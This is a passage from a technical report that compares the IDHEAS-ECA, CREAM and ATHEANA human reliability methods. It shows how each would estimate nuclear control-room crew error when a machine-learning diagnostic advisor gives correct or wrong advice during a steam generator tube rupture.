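The interface table is more useful once the crew starts to act. Suppose a board operator has already closed one isolation valve by hand, and the advisor's prepared sequence assumes it is still open. The operator approves the sequence, which toggles the valve and reopens it.

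The attribute "Confusion in action maneuver states" covers this case and has a weight of 10 for action execution. The NRC staff's example is automatic resetting without a clear indication. A separate attribute, for unclear allocation of functions between people and automation, has a weight of 9. It would apply if the operator and the advisor's software could both move the valve and nobody knew which was responsible for it.

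With time pressure already in the example, the attribute for confused states raises the probability of an execution failure from 0.006 to 0.024. This attribute fits well when the screen hides the valve's state or shows it poorly. If the screen shows the state clearly and the operator approves the sequence without looking, the work-process attribute for lack of self-verification fits better. That attribute also has a weight of 10, so the probability stays the same, but the remedy would be a required check before approval instead of a new display.

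### Interteam coordination and the advisor

Typing a question to the advisor and getting an answer does not count as interteam coordination, the fifth macrocognitive function, although it resembles a supervisor telephoning the plant's chemists. The NRC definition covers interactions between teams of personnel, meaning people, while software and interfaces count as systems.

The exchange fits elsewhere in IDHEAS. The guide's list of detection activities includes acquiring information by "communicating or chatting", so asking the question and reading the answer belong under detection. Working out what the answer means for the plant belongs under understanding.

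An analyst who used interteam coordination despite its definition would get a misleadingly low error probability. Simple communication has a base probability of 0.0015, and the factors for information and scenario familiarity do not apply to this failure mode. Wrong advice that reached the operator clearly would count as successful communication. Interteam coordination would be the right choice if engineers at a remote center ran the advisor and passed its diagnosis to the control room, because that other team could garble the message or send it late.

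The table summarizes the closest match for each failure. Values below 1 are base probabilities and the others are weights.

| Failure with an advisor present | Function | Closest IDHEAS-ECA attribute | Value | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the advisor and missing the generator level | Detection | Cues for detection are not obvious | 0.05 | Partial |
| Missing a reading because the crew does not know the advisor's limits | Detection | Inadequate training or experience with sources of information | 14 | Good |
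| Anchoring on the advisor's diagnosis | Understanding | Bias or preference for wrong strategies; mismatched mental models | 0.026 | Partial |
| Misreading the confidence score | Understanding | Inconsistent interpretation of displays | 5.7 | Absent if the whole crew shares the misreading |
| Accepting an unsuitable plan | Decisionmaking | Procedure does not match the situation | 17 | Partial |
| Rejecting a sound plan without checking | Decisionmaking | Not trained to seek confirmation when dismissing critical data | 10 | Good |
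| Approving a sequence in the wrong plant state | Action execution | Confusion in action maneuver states | 10 | Good |
| Misunderstanding an exchange with the advisor | Interteam coordination | None; the exchange belongs under detection and understanding | – | Absent by definition |

### Can IDHEAS represent a crew that relies too much on the advisor?

IDHEAS may be able to represent overreliance even though none of its 20 factors is called trust. A fair test is to take one instance of overreliance and look for attributes that describe the behavior, whatever their names.

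In the easier version of the tube rupture, the radiation detectors work, and the probability of a failure of understanding is 0.06 without an advisor. In the same scenario with an advisor, the advisor wrongly ranks a coolant leak first. The crew accepts the diagnosis, dismisses the radiation reading as a faulty detector, and stops looking for other evidence.

Four attributes in the NRC tables could describe this crew. The calculation below adds each one separately and leaves the other attributes, including time pressure, unchanged.

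| Attribute chosen | Probability of a failure of understanding |
|---|---|
| Bias or mismatched mental model | 0.11 |
| No training to seek confirmation when dismissing critical data | 0.33 |
| Data collection stopped too early because of poor training on system failure modes | 0.48 |
| No guidance to seek confirmation when data may mislead | 0.92 |

The claim is wrong as stated, because IDHEAS can represent the behavior in several ways. But the error probability for the same behavior ranges from 0.11 to 0.92, depending on which cause the analyst selects.

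The three higher values all require a deficiency in training or guidance. If the plant's training and written guidance both tell crews to confirm a diagnosis, an analyst following the rules should leave those attributes out. Only the entry for bias then remains, at 0.11. Yet a well-trained crew may still stop checking because the advisor has been right in every exercise for two years. No attribute accounts for the advisor's record, and the entry for bias has no stronger level for a crew that has come to depend on the advisor.

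A narrower version of the criticism is therefore valid. IDHEAS can represent overreliance that comes from poor preparation, but it has few ways to represent overreliance that comes from good experience with the advisor.

### The data behind the attributes

The weights and base probabilities come from IDHEAS-DATA, the NRC's collection of human error data. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023), a paper on the risks of human–AI collaboration, counts 555 combinations of attributes and detailed activities that have an error probability in IDHEAS-DATA. It gives the source of these probabilities as SACADA, a database of operators' simulator training, but according to the NRC, its staff drew on many kinds of sources and planned to use SACADA data for later updates.

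The IDHEAS-ECA tables rarely identify the evidence behind an individual number. None of the base attributes describes a decision aid, and the tables do not show whether any base probability comes from an experiment that used one. An analyst can trace an entry back through IDHEAS-DATA, but an analyst who has not done so should treat applying the entry to software advice as a judgment.

Outside reviewers have checked other aspects of the database. *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis* (Chang, Xing and DeJesus Segarra, 2021) reports that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had finished checking whether the NRC staff used the literature correctly, but had not yet determined whether the equation for combining several factors was appropriate. Data can pass both checks without including any case of an operator reading a machine's diagnosis.

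*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes an earlier experiment on a system that helped people identify the right procedure for an abnormal event at a nuclear plant. The participants were 32 graduate students with backgrounds similar to those of new operators. With the system, they made fewer wrong decisions and had a lower mental workload, and they preferred to use it.

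That result would be hard to convert into an IDHEAS value even with the full error counts. Good conditions can only remove or weaken attributes, so a helpful aid cannot have a weight below 1. The analyst most needs a number for what happens when the aid is wrong, and an average improvement does not provide one.

A more useful experiment would give some participants wrong advice and others no advice on the same accidents. If, hypothetically, 10 percent of unaided crews and 30 percent of crews with wrong advice misdiagnosed the accident, the weight for wrong advice would be 3. Results from licensed operators would be more persuasive than results from students, given how the NRC staff rank their sources.

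The NRC has commissioned Park and colleagues to examine how the level of automation (high, low or none) in detecting cues and executing actions affects human reliability. The results could improve the attributes for those two functions, but would not address understanding and decisionmaking, where a diagnostic advisor has most of its influence and where the fit is weakest.

Much of the wider literature treats AI as a tool for monitoring operators and analyzing human error. The AI section of *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is about using AI to detect errors in real time, estimate operators' mental states, and support the reliability analysis itself. Such tools may help analysts, but an analyst assessing a machine-learning advisor also needs data on the errors the advisor causes.

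### The tube rupture with an advisor

The running example again has failed radiation detectors. The following calculation at first changes only the value for understanding and keeps those for detection, decisionmaking and action execution. This choice shows the effect of the diagnosis separately.

In the first case, the advisor correctly ranks a tube rupture first and names the right generator. An optimistic analyst might decide that this advice fully replaces the missing radiation reading and set the information value to zero. Pc would then fall from 0.46 to 0.084, its value with working detectors.

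This is too generous, because the crew still has detectors that read normal and now has an advisor that contradicts them. The information table gives "Conflicts in key information" a base probability of 0.05. Using it gives a Pc of 0.18, so correct advice still helps a great deal.

If the advisor instead ranks a coolant leak first, its diagnosis agrees with the dead detectors. The analyst could use the entry for misleading key information, which has a base probability of 0.3 and gives a Pc of 0.65.

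The analyst must also decide whether the crew can easily predict the advisor's behavior. The NRC worksheet offers standard wording for "no impact", on the grounds that training should make control room systems transparent to operators. Training can teach a crew the advisor's inputs and where it has failed in tests, but is much less likely to let them predict how a trained model will respond to an unfamiliar combination of readings. The weight of 2 therefore seems more defensible.

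| Case | Information value | Weight for an unpredictable system | Failure of understanding | Pc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advisor | 0.2 | none | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Correct advice replaces the missing reading | 0 | none | 0.06 | 0.084 |
| Correct advice conflicts with the detectors | 0.05 | none | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Correct advice conflicts with the detectors | 0.05 | 2 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Wrong advice | 0.3 | none | 0.64 | 0.65 |
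| Wrong advice | 0.3 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

These results are not enough to determine whether the plant is safer with the advisor, because that depends on how often the advice is right. The IDHEAS-ECA formulas have no term for this frequency, but the analyst can calculate Pc separately for correct and wrong advice and weight each result by the probability of that kind of advice.

Without the weight for an unpredictable system, the advisor lowers the overall error probability if it is right in more than about 40 percent of cases like this one. Adding the weight, which depends on a single judgment about transparency, raises that threshold to about 71 percent.

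The accuracy in the calculation has to come from tests with failed detectors. An advisor might identify 95 percent of simulated accidents correctly and still get most of the cases with failed detectors wrong, if its training data contained few of them.

The information table can also hide the effect of wrong advice. An analyst who has already chosen the value of 0.3 for the misleading detectors starts from a Pc of 0.65. Since 0.3 is the highest value in the table, wrong advice that agrees with the detectors adds nothing unless the analyst also selects another attribute.

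A confidence score could reduce the harm if it dropped reliably whenever the readings were unlike the training data. The crew could then set the advice aside, and Pc would return to 0.46, its value without an advisor. The table gives a value of 0.05 when a source may be unreliable and personnel probably recognize this. That describes the crew's view of the advisor well enough, but using it alone would leave out the missing radiation reading and give a Pc of 0.18. It would then appear that a wrong advisor with a reliable confidence score makes the diagnosis much easier.

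The other failure modes matter less in this example, except for an unsuitable plan. If the advice is correct but the prepared sequence is confusing about valve states, Pc rises only from 0.18 to 0.19. If the diagnosis is correct but the proposed plan does not suit the situation, the weight of 17 for a mismatched procedure raises Pc from 0.18 to 0.37. An advisor that only diagnoses would avoid this risk, though the crew would have to do its own planning.

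The NRC guidance calls for less recovery credit when the recovery depends on the same context as the original mistake. An advisor that reads the same failed detectors as the crew is a poor means of correcting a misdiagnosis that those detectors helped to cause, even if it keeps updating its diagnosis. The recovery factor should stay at 1 unless tests show that the advisor can change its ranking in time.

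The advice could raise or lower the time component (Pt). With the NRC's wider default spread, Pt was about 0.085 when the median crew needed 20 minutes and had 30. If correct advice cut the median to 15 minutes, Pt would fall to about 0.01. If the crew spent two extra minutes checking the advice, Pt would rise to about 0.15. Checking protects the crew against a wrong diagnosis, so an analyst who credits it under the understanding failure mode should also include the time it takes in Pt.

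## Context and control modes in CREAM

An IDHEAS calculation starts with the task and then adds the context, whereas Erik Hollnagel started with the context. In *Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM)*, Hollnagel (1998) argued that working conditions determine how much control people have over their actions, and that this control largely determines how reliably they act.

The reasoning behind CREAM begins with a shift in industrial work from "doing" to "thinking", that is, from manual skill to diagnosis and planning. Hollnagel described this shift in *CREAM*, an introduction on his website written around 2002. When the hard part of a task is deciding which switch to turn, a fixed error rate for turning a switch is of little use.

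CREAM has a basic version for screening and an extended version for estimating individual probabilities. The two versions treat a diagnostic aid very differently.

### Nine conditions and four control modes

The analyst describes the context by rating nine common performance conditions. Each level either improves reliability, has no significant effect or reduces it.

| Condition | Improves | No significant effect | Reduces |
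|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy of organization | Very efficient | Efficient | Inefficient; deficient |
| Working conditions | Advantageous | Compatible | Incompatible |
| Adequacy of man-machine interface and operational support | Supportive | Adequate; tolerable | Inappropriate |
| Availability of procedures and plans | Appropriate | Acceptable | Inappropriate |
| Number of simultaneous goals | – | Fewer than capacity; matching capacity | More than capacity |
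| Available time | Adequate | Temporarily inadequate | Continuously inadequate |
| Time of day | – | Day | Night |
| Adequacy of training and expertise | Adequate, high experience | Adequate, limited experience | Inadequate |
| Crew collaboration quality | Very efficient | Efficient; inefficient | Deficient |

An advisor fits most obviously under the third condition, called the interface condition below, because Hollnagel's definition covers the information on control panels and computer workstations and the support operators get from decision aids.

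The nine ratings together point to one of four control modes, each with an interval for the probability that an action fails.

| Control mode | How a crew might handle the tube rupture | Probability interval |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Plans the isolation and cooldown together, with time to consider both | 0.000005 to 0.01 |
| Tactical | Follows the emergency procedure, with small departures | 0.001 to 0.1 |
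| Opportunistic | Reacts to whichever alarm stands out, or to a resemblance to a past drill | 0.01 to 0.5 |
| Scrambled | Acts haphazardly, having lost track of the plant | 0.1 to 1 |

These are the intervals in *Sensitivity analysis of the CREAM method for Human Reliability* (Bedford and Bayley, 2008), an unpublished working paper that remains the most useful numerical check on the method. Other papers, including *Human reliability analysis of high-temperature molten metal operation based on fuzzy CREAM* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2021), start the strategic interval at 0.00005, ten times higher. The higher figure is probably a copying error, because the 2021 paper's curve for that mode starts at 10 to the power −5.3, which is about 0.000005.

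### The basic method applied to the tube rupture

After rating the conditions, the analyst adjusts the ratings to account for how the conditions influence each other. For example, if at least two of the three ratings for working conditions, interface and procedures indicate reduced reliability, the number of simultaneous goals should count as reducing it too. Similar rules apply to working conditions, available time and crew collaboration. The interface condition is an input to three of these four rules, so a change in operator support can count more than once.

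The rule for simultaneous goals is also flawed because it can require an analyst to count that condition as improving reliability, although the condition has no such level. Bedford and Bayley left the condition at "no significant effect" in such cases.

The analyst then counts the conditions that improve reliability and those that reduce it, and plots the two counts on Hollnagel's diagram. In an example from Wu and colleagues, five conditions reduced reliability and three improved it, which put the operator in opportunistic control.

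For the tube rupture with failed radiation detectors, suppose the analyst rates the interface as inappropriate because it hides the clearest sign of the accident. The crew is experienced, so training is rated as improving reliability. Available time is temporarily inadequate, which has no effect in this method, and the other six conditions are also neutral. With one condition reducing reliability, one improving it, and no correction to make, the crew is in tactical control, with an error probability between 0.001 and 0.1.

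If an advisor correctly ranks the tube rupture first, the analyst might upgrade the interface to "supportive". The count then becomes no conditions reducing reliability and two improving it, which is still tactical. A more cautious analyst would choose "adequate", because the detectors are still dead, and would also reach the tactical region. If the advice is wrong, the interface stays "inappropriate" and the count is the same as without an advisor. The basic method therefore gives the same interval in all three cases.

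The upper end of that interval is 100 times its lower end, so even a large benefit could go undetected within it. A crew whose counts lay next to a boundary might change mode, but the tactical and opportunistic intervals overlap between 0.01 and 0.1, so it could do so without any fall in its error probability. Bedford and Bayley found that, of all 31,104 combinations of levels, 52 percent lead to tactical control and 37 percent to opportunistic. Most changes to a single condition will therefore leave the estimate in one of these two overlapping intervals.

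The basic version is still useful for finding the tasks that need closer study, as Hollnagel intended, but it is not enough to decide whether to install an advisor.

### From activities to weighted probabilities

The extended method also accounts for the task. The analyst divides the event into steps and assigns each step a cognitive activity from a list of fifteen, such as monitor, diagnose or execute. Each activity draws on one or more of four functions: observation, interpretation, planning and execution. Regulating the cooldown rate, for instance, combines observation and execution. Interpretation corresponds roughly to understanding in IDHEAS.

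The analyst next chooses the most likely of 13 failure types for each step and looks up its nominal probability. The nine conditions then supply nine weights, which depend on the function, and the analyst multiplies everything together:

P(adjusted) = P(nominal) × w1 × w2 × … × w9, with a maximum of 1

Several bad conditions compound quickly because this formula multiplies their effects, whereas IDHEAS adds the effects of most of its factors. Bedford and Bayley found that nearly 10 percent of the results across all failure types and combinations of conditions reach the maximum of 1.

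Hollnagel's weights are below, with the best and worst value for each condition.

| Condition | Observation | Interpretation | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organization | 1 | 1 | 0.8–2 | 0.8–2 |
| Working conditions | 0.8–2 | 0.8–2 | 1 | 0.8–2 |
| Interface and operational support | 0.5–5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5–5 |
| Procedures and plans | 0.8–2 | 1 | 0.5–5 | 0.8–2 |
| Simultaneous goals | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–5 | 1–2 |
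| Available time | 0.5–5 | 0.5–5 | 0.5–5 | 0.5–5 |
| Time of day | 1–1.2 | 1–1.2 | 1–1.2 | 1–1.2 |
| Training and expertise | 0.8–2 | 0.5–5 | 0.5–5 | 0.8–2 |
| Crew collaboration | 0.5–2 | 0.5–2 | 0.5–2 | 0.5–5 |

Published versions of CREAM's numbers vary, but these weights exactly reproduce the extremes that Bedford and Bayley report. Multiplying the worst values in each column gives 960, 240, 3,000 and 4,800, and multiplying the best gives 0.064, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.0512. The products would not match if the interface had any weight other than 1 for interpretation and the rest of the table stayed the same.

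A worked example from the French nuclear safety institute IRSN is also consistent with this. *A French Experiment About CREAM* (Fauchille and Roisin, 2016) starts with a nominal probability of 0.03 for a missed action. Incompatible working conditions and too many goals each double it, and good procedures multiply it by 0.8. The result is 0.096, which the paper reports as 0.09.

### A diagnostic aid that leaves diagnosis unchanged

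The weight of 1 means that the interface condition has no effect on interpretation. The probability of a faulty diagnosis is therefore the same whether an analyst rates an advisor as supportive or inappropriate, even though the advisor's purpose is to help with diagnosis.

The tube rupture example shows how odd the consequences are. The table keeps the ratings from the basic method, so only the weights for training and the interface differ from 1. The failure types are illustrative.

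| Step | Failure type | Nominal probability | Without an advisor (interface inappropriate) | With correct advice (interface supportive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the rising generator level | Observation not made | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.028 |
| Identify the rupture | Faulty diagnosis | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Decide how to isolate the generator | Inadequate plan | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Close the valves | Action on wrong object | 0.0005 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
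| Whole event | Any of the above | – | 0.36 | 0.13 |

The advisor appears to cut the total by almost two-thirds, but nearly all of the improvement comes from observation. Some of that improvement could be real, since a correct ranking may prompt an operator to look at the generator levels. The tenfold fall in valve errors is harder to defend, because the advisor in this case only diagnoses and has no part in closing valves. That fall occurs because an analyst normally sets the conditions once for the whole activity, so anything that improves the "interface" rating also improves the estimate for every action that uses the interface.

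Fauchille and Roisin had a similar problem with workers outside the control room, who might have one simple job in a smoke-filled room while the control room crew was calm but overloaded. They solved it by rating the conditions separately for each place. An analyst could rate the conditions separately for each step here, with the valve interface rated as adequate throughout. This would remove the credit for execution, but the diagnosis would still not improve.

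CREAM has a larger gap in how it handles wrong advice. The failed detectors already put the interface at its lowest level, so the total stays at 0.36 when the advisor wrongly ranks an ordinary coolant leak first. With working detectors, wrong advice could still raise only the observation and execution values, so the probability of a faulty diagnosis would stay at 0.10 even if the crew believed the advisor completely.

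An analyst can adjust the failure probability for interpretation through other conditions, and training is the strongest candidate. If the crew has not been trained in the advisor's limits, the analyst might rate training as inadequate, which changes its interpretation weight from 0.5 to 5 and raises the probability of a faulty diagnosis from 0.10 to 1. That is a large penalty for a gap in one course, and it would apply equally when the advice was right.

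### How far apart the two versions are

The two versions also give conflicting results in the example. The basic method gave an interval of 0.001 to 0.1. The extended method gave 0.28 for the observation failure without an advisor, which is above that interval, and 0.0002 for the valve error with an advisor, which is below it.

This is typical. For each combination of conditions, Bedford and Bayley calculated all 13 adjusted failure probabilities and compared them with the interval for the corresponding control mode. All 13 fell within the interval in less than 1 percent of combinations. On average, about 70 percent of the probabilities did, which is respectable for a rough screening tool but too low for a simplified version of the same model. Bedford and Bayley concluded that the two versions are separate methods.

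In a proposed replacement for the basic version, the analyst subtracts the number of reducing conditions from the number of improving ones and uses a fitted curve to estimate the combined weight for each function. This halves the average uncertainty but treats every condition as equally relevant. In the tube rupture, correct advice would move the score from 0 to 2, and the central estimate for interpretation failures would fall from about 0.075 to 0.030. The exact weights in the underlying table allow no such improvement, so an analyst who used the shortcut to assess an advisor would credit it with an unsupported benefit.

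The nominal values also differ between sources. Larouzee, Martin and Calmon (2023), in *Human reliability assessment method applied to investigate human factors in NDT*, list 0.02 for a faulty diagnosis and 0.007 for a missed observation, both a tenth of the values used above. With their numbers, the total without an advisor falls from 0.36 to 0.044. The higher values fit Bedford and Bayley's calculations, which cite the table in Hollnagel's book. An analyst should check the book before using either set, because the choice affects the result here more than the advisor does.

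The choice of failure type can matter as much. For closing a valve in time, Fauchille and Roisin choose "missed action", with a nominal value of 0.03. That value would give 0.12 for the valve step without an advisor, 60 times the figure for acting on the wrong object. Bedford and Bayley warn that picking the "most likely" failure before considering the conditions can leave out the failure that ends up most probable.

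### Conditions that carry over and conditions that do not

Available time, the number of simultaneous goals and crew collaboration can keep their definitions when the support is a machine-learning system, but their ratings may change. If checking the system's advice uses up the crew's spare time, available time could change from adequate to temporarily inadequate, which doubles the probability of every failure type. Monitoring the system may also give the crew more goals than they can handle at once. Crew collaboration still describes how well people work together, including whether a board operator feels able to question a diagnosis that the supervisor has accepted.

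The best level for training is "adequate, high experience", and a crew that has used a reliable advisor for years would seem to qualify. The analyst would then halve the probability of a faulty diagnosis, even though the crew may have come to rely on the advisor too much. The definition can stay, but analysts should base the rating on the crew's experience of diagnosing the plant, including practice with bad advice.

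The category of procedures and plans needs a clearer boundary. Hollnagel's definition covers prepared guidance and familiar responses, but not a plan from the advisor. Rating such a plan as an "appropriate" procedure would halve the estimated probability of a planning failure before anyone had checked the plan.

The interface condition needs the most revision. Its levels describe a lasting quality of the equipment, but an advisor can be right in one accident and wrong in the next with the same screen and software. It would make more sense to rate the display and the advice separately, and to give the advice a weight for interpretation. Bedford and Bayley recommended looking for further conditions that would distinguish one diagnosis from another, because the combined weight varies by a factor of only 2,400 for interpretation, compared with 93,750 for execution.

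CREAM has no measured value for such a weight. Suppose for illustration that advice affected interpretation as strongly as the interface now affects observation, with a weight of 0.5 when right and 5 when wrong. The probability of a faulty diagnosis would be 0.05 with correct advice, 0.5 with wrong advice and 0.10 with none. The advisor would then have to be right in at least 89 percent of comparable accidents to do more good than harm at this step. This threshold is higher than the 40 and 71 percent in the IDHEAS example and depends entirely on the borrowed weights. But any pair of weights would at least include the advisor's accuracy in the analysis.

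### Fuzzy and Bayesian versions

Many later papers try to replace CREAM's intervals with a single number and to allow for uncertain ratings. *A new hybrid approach to human error probability quantification* criticizes both of Hollnagel's versions as deterministic because the analyst has to choose one level for each condition, even when the choice is doubtful. The paper lists probabilistic, fuzzy and simplified alternatives going back to 2001.

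Wu and colleagues combined fuzzy sets with a Bayesian network in a study of 13 jobs at a Chinese steelworks. Four experts scored each condition from 0 to 100. The fuzzy sets turned each score into partial membership of neighboring levels, so an organization could be 80 percent "efficient" and 20 percent "inefficient". The Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, then converted these memberships into a probability for each control mode. For the driver of a molten-iron tanker, the probabilities were 90.5 percent tactical, 8.9 percent strategic and 0.6 percent opportunistic, and a final calculation converted them into an error probability of 0.0043.

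The single number is convenient for a risk model, but it comes from the experts' scores and Hollnagel's intervals, so it adds no new evidence about how often workers fail. Wu and colleagues treat agreement with the basic method for two of the jobs as validation, but that agreement shows only that the new calculation is consistent with the old one.

One advantage of the probabilistic versions is that they can represent an advisor that is sometimes wrong. If its advice is right four times in five, an analyst could enter the interface as 80 percent likely to be supportive and 20 percent likely to be inappropriate. As in the IDHEAS calculation, the 80 percent would have to come from tests with failed detectors.

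*Quantitative Study on Human Error in Emergency Activities* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which examines chemical spills on roads, averages the nine weights instead of multiplying them as Hollnagel does. Any single bad condition then has less effect, because it is averaged with eight others. In the tube rupture, moving the interface from inappropriate to supportive would reduce the probability of a missed observation by about a third under averaging, from 0.10 to 0.065, compared with nine-tenths under multiplication.

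### Nuclear uses and the question of validation

Nuclear analysts have used CREAM mostly where other methods don't fit well. IRSN's usual method for control room actions relies on simulator runs in which crews followed emergency procedures, so it did not suit the response to a hydrogen leak during normal operation. Fauchille and Roisin first tested CREAM on about ten events that IRSN or the utility EDF had already analyzed by other methods, and got results of the same order of magnitude. IRSN then used it for about thirty failures to stop a leak, with probabilities ranging from 0.0012 to 1, the latter where there was clearly too little time.

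Larouzee and colleagues applied the extended version to inspectors who read X-ray and gamma-ray images of welds in French nuclear plants. They started from a 2016 leak at a weld that inspectors had radiographed three times. Five qualified people had made six readings of the images without recording a crack, although a later review found a 70-millimeter mark. Wu and colleagues also mention a simplified CREAM analysis of steam generator tube ruptures at the Qinshan plant in China.

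In the IRSN trial, colleagues rating the same event chose different levels because the descriptions were too vague. For example, control rooms always have some alarm noise, and CREAM does not define when it becomes "incompatible" with the work. Fauchille and Roisin responded with a user's guide that sets default ratings and records the reason for every exception. They also asked whether the problem is specific to CREAM or common to most context-based methods. A similar guide would help with rating advisors if it specified which test results justify a rating of "supportive".

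Analysts who follow the same guide can agree and still be wrong. Kim and Park (2018), in *Suggestions of HRA Method Improvement for the Practical Assessment of Human Reliability*, object that the quantitative results of second-generation methods, including CREAM, lack empirical support. Larouzee and colleagues say that independent studies have validated the model behind the control modes, citing 2001 work by Stanton and colleagues. But evidence that people shift between control modes would not show that the probability of failure under tactical control is between 0.001 and 0.1. IRSN's comparison does not provide that evidence either, because its benchmark was mainly other methods' estimates. Bedford and Bayley note that Hollnagel himself offered the weights and probabilities as plausible rather than definitive.

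In 2012, Hollnagel added a disclaimer to his web page calling CREAM obsolete. He objected that it focused on how actions fail instead of how performance varies, that it supported the idea of "error", and that it examined only the human part of a system. Analysts have kept using it, and Xiao and colleagues still presented it as a representative method in 2025. The objection about the human part is the most relevant to an advisor, because an analyst rating the crew's working conditions has nowhere to record that the same failed detectors can mislead both the crew and the software.

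## Misleading indications and error-forcing contexts

ATHEANA, unlike CREAM, starts from situations in which the plant can mislead the crew. The NRC set out the full method in a technical report in 2000, and a later NRC user's guide simplified the part that deals with future accidents. ATHEANA's developers had studied serious accidents and concluded that trained crews with good procedures rarely cause them by skipping a step or overlooking a meter. Crews make the damaging mistakes when the plant does something their training and procedures did not prepare them for.

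An unsafe act is an action that plant personnel take wrongly, or fail to take when needed, leaving the plant less safe. One human failure event can include several unsafe acts. For example, if a reactor loses its normal means of removing heat, the crew may have to pump in water and release steam through a relief valve (feed-and-bleed cooling). The crew can fail by never starting this or by stopping it too soon, and different circumstances would lead to each mistake. How an operator stops a pump can also matter, because a pump switched to "off" may restart on a new automatic signal, while one locked out at its switch needs an operator to release it.

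An error-forcing context is a combination of plant conditions and PIFs that makes an unsafe act more likely. The combination matters because a failed detector may do little harm if the crew is trained to doubt it, and a gap in training may go unnoticed for years until the detector fails. The NRC staff explain that, despite the name, the context does not guarantee the unsafe act. They describe the act as "very likely" in the 2000 summary and "more likely" in the user's guide. An analyst should therefore not assume a probability near 1 just because a situation is called error-forcing.

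### The relief-valve lamp at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. The valve sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that controls reactor pressure. A lamp on the control panel went out when the control system sent the signal to close the valve. The lamp showed that signal, not the valve's position, so the crew had reason to think the valve had closed while coolant was still escaping through it.

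The water level in the pressurizer, which operators used to judge how much coolant the reactor held, also supported the mistake. With steam escaping from the top of the pressurizer, water rose into it even as coolant boiled away elsewhere. According to the NRC account, the crew concluded that the system was full, stopped all safety injection, and did not reverse that decision as conditions got worse. The NRC event record lists evidence that the crew overlooked for a prolonged period, including symptoms of the leak, its effects on the reactor coolant pumps, and thermocouple readings that showed core damage.

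In ATHEANA's terms, the human failure event was the loss of high-pressure injection, and the unsafe act was stopping the pumps. This was an error of commission because the pumps would have kept running if the crew had not intervened. The plant conditions in the error-forcing context included the stuck valve, the rising level and a temporary loss of auxiliary feedwater. The design of the lamp was a performance-influencing factor (PIF). None of these alone would necessarily have led to the accident, but the lamp falsely indicated a closed valve and the level falsely indicated plenty of water, and each indication made the other more believable.

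US plants changed their procedures, training and equipment after the accident. Yet a 1995 NRC study, cited in the ATHEANA report, found 14 events in 41 months in which operators wrongly bypassed or disabled a safety system, so replacing one bad lamp would not have solved the problem. The count does not give an error probability because it excludes the occasions when crews correctly left such systems running.

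### Searching for deviations from the expected accident

In ATHEANA, the analyst begins with the nominal scenario, which is the accident as described in the plant's risk model. Risk models usually assume that equipment fails completely and at once, that all crews behave alike, and that the instruments work. The analyst reviews 16 PIFs against this scenario and notes any weaknesses, such as a procedure with no instruction to return to earlier steps.

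In the next step, the most distinctive part of the method, the analyst looks for plausible ways the accident could differ from the nominal scenario and lead the crew into error. The analyst does this using guide words borrowed from hazard studies in the chemical industry. The table applies six of them to the tube rupture, with illustrative answers.

| Guide word | Possible deviation |
|---|---|
| No or not | Secondary radiation readings do not rise because the detectors have failed |
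| Smaller | The leak is small, so reactor-side pressure falls gradually |
| Late | The chemists' sample arrives after the crew has chosen a procedure |
| Slower | The level in the damaged generator rises slowly because automatic controls cut its feedwater |
| Partial | An isolation valve closes only partway |
| As well as | An unrelated pump fails and sets off its own alarms |

The user's guide also has checklists of situations that are hard to interpret. In a "garden path" problem, strong early evidence points to a simple but wrong explanation, and the correct symptoms appear later. Other checklist questions cover false readings that match an expected situation and values that a computer calculates from a failed instrument. The 2000 report adds searches of the procedures and of support systems shared by several pieces of equipment. A final search works in reverse, starting with common human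 tendencies and looking for plant conditions that would turn them into unsafe acts.

Crews can also deviate from the nominal scenario. In an NRC study of overcooling, which can threaten a pressurized reactor vessel, one crew worked through its procedures so methodically that it reached the relevant steps after the danger had arisen. Some of its members had recognized the conditions fairly early. An average over all crews would hide this problem.

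The search could go on indefinitely, so the analyst drops deviations that are too unlikely or that the crew could easily recover from. The NRC staff also see little point in searching for worse contexts when an event already has an error probability above about 0.3.

### The context-weighted sum

ATHEANA combines the remaining contexts in one formula. For a human failure event (HFE) in accident scenario S:

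P(HFE | S) = Σᵢ Σⱼ P(EFCᵢ | S) × P(UAⱼ | EFCᵢ, S)

EFCᵢ is the i-th context, including the nominal one, and UAⱼ is the j-th unsafe act. The first probability is how often the context occurs in this accident, and the second is how often the crew commits the unsafe act in that context. Adding the probabilities of the unsafe acts is exact only if the acts cannot happen together, but the error is small when the probabilities are low.

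Suppose that misleading indications occur in 2 percent of accidents of some kind, that half of crews then make the critical mistake, and that only 3 crews in 1,000 make it otherwise:

(0.02 × 0.5) + (0.98 × 0.003) = 0.0100 + 0.0029 ≈ 0.013

The rare context supplies about three quarters of the total. An analyst who overlooked it would report 0.003, which is too low by a factor of four. The breakdown also affects what a plant should fix, because halving the frequency of misleading indications would reduce the total by 38 percent, while halving the error probability in ordinary conditions would reduce it by only 11 percent.

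Fairly ordinary conditions can create a context that matters to risk. In an invented example from the NRC user's guide, the nominal error probability for feed-and-bleed cooling is 0.005. Extra alarms occur in half of the accidents in the example, and a quarter of crews are unusually methodical. The two coincide in one accident out of eight, and the error probability is then 0.3. That context alone contributes about seven times as much risk as the original estimate. The NRC staff acknowledge that the benefit of searching for error-forcing contexts depends on finding ones that are both troublesome and reasonably likely.

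Searching for error-forcing contexts sometimes changes the risk estimate little. The IDHEAS calculation gave the tube rupture crew a Pc of 0.46 with failed detectors and 0.084 with working ones. If the detectors failed in 2 percent of ruptures, the weighted total would be 0.092, and the failed detectors would account for only a tenth of it. The Pc in the bad context is about the same as in the previous calculation, but the Pc in the ordinary context is much higher, and a rare error-forcing context dominates the risk only when crews seldom fail without it.

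### How IDHEAS treats bad information

In IDHEAS, misleading indications come under information availability and reliability. The NRC table for this factor has seven levels, each with the same base probability for understanding and decisionmaking.

| State of the information | Base probability |
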